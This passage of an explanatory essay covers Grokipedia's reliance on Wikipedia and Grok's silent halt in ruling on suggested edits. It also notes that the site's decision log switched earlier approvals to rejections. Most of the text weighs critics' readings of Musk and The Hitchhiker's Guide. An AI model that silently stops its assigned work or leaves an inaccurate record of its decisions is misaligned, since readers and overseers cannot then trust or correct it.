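Much of Grokipedia's first edition came from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two after collecting 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the total, within three days of the launch. It classed 56% of them as basically derivative of the English Wikipedia. Taha Yasseri had earlier reviewed 1,800 heavily edited Wikipedia articles that also had Grokipedia entries, and likewise found the new versions highly derivative. Yasseri added that Grokipedia "privileges fluency and narrative over attribution", so readers get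 less help tracing a claim to its source.

Grokipedia also differs from Wikipedia in its choice of sources. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a Lawfare podcast that Musk objected to Wikipedia's public list of sources that its editors consider reputable. Wikipedia would not count the conspiracy website Infowars as reputable, but Grokipedia cites it in places. Still, DiResta did not think Grokipedia was "a terrible product", and described its entry on her as two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane.

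Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes for Grok to accept or reject. In the early months, Grok decided on half of all suggestions within about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson (2026) showed in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that these decisions later stopped. They noticed suggestions that had waited for more than six weeks and wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they tested it by submitting a plain fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had already suggested it, and Grok had not ruled on any of the requests. SpaceX owned Grokipedia by then, but Grokipedia's page on the company still did not mention the sale.

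They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. On the ChatGPT page, Grok approved 12 suggestions on 24 April and none afterwards. Archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date showed no changes to the article text, so Grok was not secretly editing articles. Spam does not explain the halt, since 97% of the suggestions were factual corrections and Grok had previously accepted about three-quarters of such corrections.

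The log of past decisions had also become unreliable. Grokipedia appears to have rewritten its articles in bulk on 14 March, and suggestions that referred to deleted passages switched from "approved" to "rejected". On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten early edits switched in this way, although the article seems to include the changes they proposed.

DiResta and Robertson did not know whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had given up on the project. By their August report, Grokipedia had grown to more than six million articles, and Musk had not posted about it since February. A reference work whose errors cannot be corrected is a poor tool for seeking truth, however good its articles were in April. Those errors can also spread through other AI systems. An analysis from March 2026 found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and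 Google's AI Mode, compared with some 25 million of Wikipedia.

### Grok at the end of 2026

SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it had bought xAI (O'Brien, 2026). On 6 July, a few weeks after SpaceX went public, xAI became SpaceXAI (Gizmodo, 2026). Grok had meanwhile become less prominent in public. In March the company stopped it from answering non-paying users' questions in posts on X, where "@Grok is this true?" had become a catchphrase.

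The newest full release is Grok 4.7, from 21 September 2026. Musk said on 10 November that its successor, Grok 4.8, had entered reinforcement learning before a limited rollout (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). As of 6 December, the company had not given a release date (Schock, *Grok 4.8*, 2026).

Truth-seeking has lasted as a slogan. When the company launched Grok 4.5 in July, mainly as a tool for coding and office work, Musk still called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Grok's rebelliousness has not lasted as well. In 2023 xAI promised answers to questions that other systems reject, but in its Grok 4.7 announcement SpaceXAI calls the new model the strongest it has tested "on refusals and jailbreak resistance" (a jailbreak is a trick for getting round a model's rules).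 These refusals concern dangerous requests, such as help with cyberattacks, more than controversial opinions.

That announcement doesn't mention Adams or the Guide, and it contains no jokes. It was written for programmers and businesses, so the omission is weak evidence about Musk's own enthusiasm. In his 2026 interview with Patel, he was still talking about expanding human consciousness, an idea he has linked to *Hitchhiker's* since at least 2013.

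## The dispute over Musk's reading of Adams, 2021 to 2026

Most of the argument about whether Musk understands *Hitchhiker's* goes back to Jill Lepore, a Harvard historian and staff writer for the *New Yorker*. In 2021, two years before Grok, she made a five-part podcast called *Elon Musk: The Evening Rocket* about "Muskism", her name for an extreme form of capitalism opposed to regulation and aimed at expanding beyond the Earth. In Michigan Public's April 2022 interview *How a love of sci-fi drives Elon Musk*, she says that Musk's politics are elusive and that his remarks about science fiction are the best way to discover them.

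### Luxury planets and a typewriter

Lepore's case in *How Elon Musk Went from Superhero to Supervillain*, a *New Yorker* essay from September 2023, begins with Magrathea, the planet whose people make other planets to order. She quotes Adams on the old Galactic Empire, where many men became extremely rich and "no one was really poor, at least, no one worth speaking of". The rich merchants grow bored and find fault with every world they settle, because the climate is wrong in the late afternoon or the sea is the wrong shade of pink, so they start paying for custom-made planets. Lepore calls the story a satirical indictment of imperialism, among other things, and says that Adams "wasn't crafting an instruction manual for mega-rich luxury planet builders".

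Lepore also points out that Adams wrote the radio series on a typewriter with an "End Apartheid" sticker on its side. Musk grew up in South Africa under apartheid. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Elon Musk Is Getting Wrong About the Future*, an interview about the podcast, Lepore says she heard the series as an indictment of extreme inequality, and of apartheid specifically. She asks how anyone could miss that, and how Musk could base a vision of the future "on a satire of that vision". In her view, he uses the story to justify sending wealthy colonists to other planets, which the story opposes.

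The Magrathea passage supports her point about wealth, and the novel goes further than the lines she quotes. Magrathea becomes so rich that the rest of the Galaxy sinks into poverty and the Empire collapses. But Adams then describes scholars in the ruins writing "smug little treatises on the value of a planned political economy", so he also mocks critics of the rich. The Magratheans sleep through the recession and set their computers to wake them when the stock market recovers.

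This passage gives less support to Lepore's point about imperialism, because its merchants buy worlds and don't conquer anyone. The Vogons would be better evidence, since they demolish an inhabited planet for a bypass and tell its people that the plans have been on display at Alpha Centauri for fifty years.

The sticker is good evidence of what Adams thought about apartheid, but poor evidence of what the story is about. The text's closest link to apartheid South Africa is the line about the poor who are not worth speaking of, which would suit many other unequal societies too.

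The comparison between Musk's plans and the luxury planets is also debatable. Rufus Griscom, who interviewed Lepore for the Next Big Idea podcast, brought up the $55 million price of a seat on a SpaceX flight. He guessed that Musk would say space travel might follow Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and then lowered its prices. Lepore replied that people accept carmaking as a private business, whereas the American government paid for the Moon missions and taxpayers could object. Some did, including civil rights activists who marched at the Kennedy Space Center the day before the 1969 launch. She thinks nobody has that chance when a billionaire pays. This is a serious argument about who should control space exploration, but it doesn't depend on anything Adams wrote.

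Lepore's criticism is stronger of a remark Musk made to his biographer Walter Isaacson, which she quotes in her 2023 essay. Musk said the book had taught him that people must "extend the scope of consciousness" to ask better questions about the answer, "which is the universe". Lepore answers flatly that *Hitchhiker's* is not a book about that, and she is right. In 2015 Vance had quoted Musk presenting the part about consciousness as his own conclusion, but by 2023 Musk was crediting the whole argument to Adams.

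### Zaphod Beeblebrox and other replies

An early reply came from a science fiction fan with no great liking for Musk. *Come for Elon Musk, best not miss* (2021), a review of Lepore's podcast, accepts that *Hitchhiker's* contains spoofs of capitalism but complains that Lepore leaves out much else. Her biggest omission, according to the reviewer, is Adams's "loving portrait" of the Galactic President, Zaphod Beeblebrox, "a Musk prototype if ever there was one". The reviewer also thinks Lepore strains to connect apartheid with space exploration, since she admits that Musk didn't support apartheid and left the country young. The reviewer further objects that Lepore faults Asimov's *Foundation* for its lack of women but not *Hitchhiker's*, which has one main female character. The series left the reviewer more sympathetic to Musk than before.

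In her 2023 essay, Lepore points out that Zaphod steals the *Heart of Gold*, the ship whose name Musk wants to use for his own. She lists Zaphod's two heads, three arms and a psychiatrist's verdict that he has "personality problems beyond the dreams of analysts". She adds that he sounds like material for *Time*'s Person of the Year, a title the magazine gave Musk in 2021.

Lepore and the reviewer both see Musk in Zaphod, but she reads the character as mockery, while the reviewer sees affection in the portrayal. The novel supports both readings. Adams gives Zaphod the best ship in the Galaxy and a lot of the fun. He also explains that the President has no real power and is there to distract people from whoever does, a job Zaphod does very well. A reader can enjoy a character like that without missing the satire. Musk's fondness for the *Heart of Gold* is therefore weak evidence that he misunderstood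 the book, though it suggests which parts he liked.

Musk's critics have said little about Grok. Slate addressed it directly in November 2023, about a week after xAI's announcement, and asked whether Musk had read the book at all. He had been talking about its plot, ship and central joke for a decade, so he very probably had.

Sam Freedman wrote one sentence about Grok in The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025), an essay on technology moguls and science fiction. He mentioned the typewriter sticker and was sure that Adams "wouldn't have been thrilled with the association". Adams died in 2001, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. Nobody from Adams's estate, family or circle of collaborators appears to have commented publicly on Grok.

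Robin Ince, a comedian who works on science programmes and has loved *Hitchhiker's* since he was young, is warier of speaking for Adams. In the 2025 Big Issue article *Douglas Adams loved much about life and the universe*, he wonders whether people now adore the series so much that they "interpret it the way they wish", as they do with Orwell, Nietzsche and the Bible. He is criticising Musk, but the same doubt applies to Musk's critics. Lepore finds an indictment of apartheid in the series, while Ince prefers the fourth book, a love story, and thinks the strangeness of a living planet is its most important idea.

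Ince has some evidence from outside the novels. Adams regarded *Last Chance to See*, his nonfiction book about species close to extinction, as his most important work. Ince takes it as a reminder that there is no second Earth to move to. He fears that Musk cares more about making Mars habitable than about looking after Earth, which already is, though Musk told CBS in 2019 that he wanted to do both.

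### New Humanist's tally

In the summer of 2025, *Elon Musk claims to be inspired by The Hitchhiker’s Guide*, in the magazine New Humanist, drew ten lessons from the whole series. It gave Musk credit for five and marked him down on the other five.

| Lessons Musk learned | Lessons Musk missed |
|---|---|
| Ask the right question | Nobody who wants power should have it |
| Obsession wins | More communication can cause more conflict |
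| People need struggle | Voters need a real choice of candidates |
| Don't rely on one planet | Nobody is useless |
| Communicate directly | Machines don't have the ultimate answer |

The tally is partly a joke, and the left-hand column is too generous. The lesson about obsession comes from the people of Krikkit, who discover that other planets exist and set out to destroy them all. Adams surely didn't intend them as a model for working 80 hours a week. In most cases the magazine matches one of Musk's habits to an episode in the books, but that doesn't show he learned the habit there. The lesson about questions is different, because Musk has said many times that he took it from Adams. New Humanist gives a useful example from engineering, where asking how to improve a part wastes time if nobody has asked whether the machine needs it.

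Adams's books support Musk's critics better than they support Musk. In the second novel, the rulers of Golgafrincham trick citizens they consider useless, including hairdressers and telephone sanitisers, into leaving on a spaceship. The rulers later die of a disease caught from a dirty telephone. New Humanist applies this to Musk's mass firings and doubts that they suit public services such as health. In another book, people who live under lizards they hate keep voting for them in case the wrong lizard gets in. New Humanist contrasts this with Musk's enthusiasm for direct democracy, and argues that whoever decides what goes on the ballot keeps much of the power.

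### The case in 2026

Lepore's book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* came out on 25 August 2026. *Rule by automation*, Szalai's (2026) *New York Times* review, quotes Lepore's definition of the Artificial State as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations". The book describes *Hitchhiker's* as an indictment of "imperialism, the uber-rich and unregulated capitalism". In the podcast Lepore focused mainly on Mars and money, but AI now has a much larger place in her argument. She says in Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* that many technology leaders seem to have read Adams's novel as a fantasy in which machines replace people "in deciding how we live our lives".

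That is a harsher charge than Musk's words support. He has always said that people should look for better questions, and has not cited Adams as a reason to let machines run their lives. He came closest in 2023, when he told Fridman that "digital" consciousness could also help in the search.

Several publications wrote about the subject that summer and autumn. WIRED published an article in August, after Musk proposed using AI to make a historically accurate version of the *Odyssey*. The article argued that anyone who treats *Hitchhiker's* as a lesson in asking questions misses its more important social criticism, according to a summary in *从马斯克到奥特曼，硅谷大佬为何总在“误读”科幻？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

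On 31 August, *The Atlantic* published Gal Beckerman's review of Lepore's book. Beckerman blames the future billionaires' misreading of science fiction on arrested development. As boys they read cautionary tales and "just thought the killer robots sounded cool", as quoted in Better Living Through Beowulf's *Tech Bros Stuck in Sci-Fi Childhood*. Beckerman also asks whether Musk failed to notice how absurd it is to wait millions of years for a computer to explain its makers to themselves. The Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *《大西洋月刊》：马斯克、蒂尔 、阿尔特曼如何误读了科幻小说* (2026), wrongly identifies those makers as the Magratheans, who built the Earth. The pan-dimensional beings built the computer, Deep Thought. The error may be Beckerman's or the translation's.

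The Finnish writer Tommi Melender (2026) makes the point about computers most strongly, arguing that 42 mocks the idea that an all-powerful supercomputer could find the meaning of life. In *Luku 42 muutti Elon Muskin elämän*, an essay published in the magazine Suomen Kuvalehti on 13 October, he calls Musk's interpretation a technocrat's narrow reading. He also thinks that a subtler reader in Musk's position would recognise himself among the rich people Adams satirises.

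Beckerman was reviewing Lepore, Melender cites her, and the WIRED article uses her term "Artificial State". These articles show that her reading has spread, but they do not independently confirm it.

### Forty-two and the lost Question

Adams's text partly supports Musk against Melender. When Deep Thought complains that its makers never knew the question, the joke is on them at least as much as on the machine. In the first novel, the search for the Question fails because the Vogons destroy the Earth, not because the task is beyond a computer. Beckerman objects that it is foolish to wait for a machine to explain one's own life, whether or not the machine could do it, and this fits the story better than Melender's objection.

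Musk's other claim, that the answer is the easy part once people have the right question, fits poorly with the first novel. Near the end, the mice who paid for the search have a lucrative chat-show appearance coming up and still have no Question. They offer to buy Arthur's brain, which may contain the Question because he was on Earth until just before it was destroyed. When he escapes, they decide to pass off "How many roads must a man walk down?" as the Question, since it sounds significant without tying them to any meaning.

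The search for the Question also fails in the sequels. In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, Arthur pulls Scrabble letters from a bag at random, hoping to draw the Question from his unconscious mind. The letters spell out "What do you get if you multiply six by nine", which is 54. The exiles from Golgafrincham had landed on prehistoric Earth and apparently spoiled the program. In *Life, the Universe and Everything*, a man forced by an overdose of truth drug to tell the whole truth explains that nobody can ever know both the Question and the Answer in the same universe.

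Musk is therefore right that Adams makes fun of people who want an answer without knowing what they are asking. But nobody in the series finds the right question and then has an easy time with the answer, and the later books rule that out. Musk could still hold the view as practical advice. It often works in engineering, where stating a problem clearly can save months of effort, but Adams's plot doesn't support it.

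### What a misreading would change

Szalai raises the possibility that Musk "simply doesn't care" what Adams meant. She is as appalled as Lepore by the decline of the humanities but doubts that better close reading would save the billionaires, or anyone else, from the future Lepore describes. Alex Cranz seems more hopeful about education. The A.V. Club's *Tech billionaires aren't juvenile science-fiction nerds, they just can't read* (2026) recommends "a couple of courses in the humanities".

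Szalai's doubt is persuasive in Musk's case. The reasons Musk gave in 2019 for founding SpaceX did not depend on Adams, so a seminar on satire would not undermine any of them.

Some of these novels may also actually contain what the billionaires like in them. Boucher and McAvan's *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* argues this about Iain M. Banks, the left-wing novelist whose fictional starships gave SpaceX's landing platforms their names. The paper argues that his utopia itself helps to justify authoritarian politics, because it allows for exceptional cases in which dirty tricks are acceptable. *Hitchhiker's* has no utopia to misuse, but it does have a glamorous president in a stolen spaceship, so a reader who enjoys him most is responding to something in the book.

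If Musk misread Adams, it would matter even less to Grok's design, since xAI has published nothing showing that the novels guided how it trained the model. Lepore's worry about machines that decide things for people does apply to Grok, which X users asked to settle whether posts were true, but it would apply equally if Musk had named *Foundation* as Grok's inspiration.

The marketing is more open to criticism because xAI itself chose to compare Grok to the Guide, and did so in the opening lines of its announcement. Readers who remember how unreliable the Guide is may not take the comparison as a compliment.
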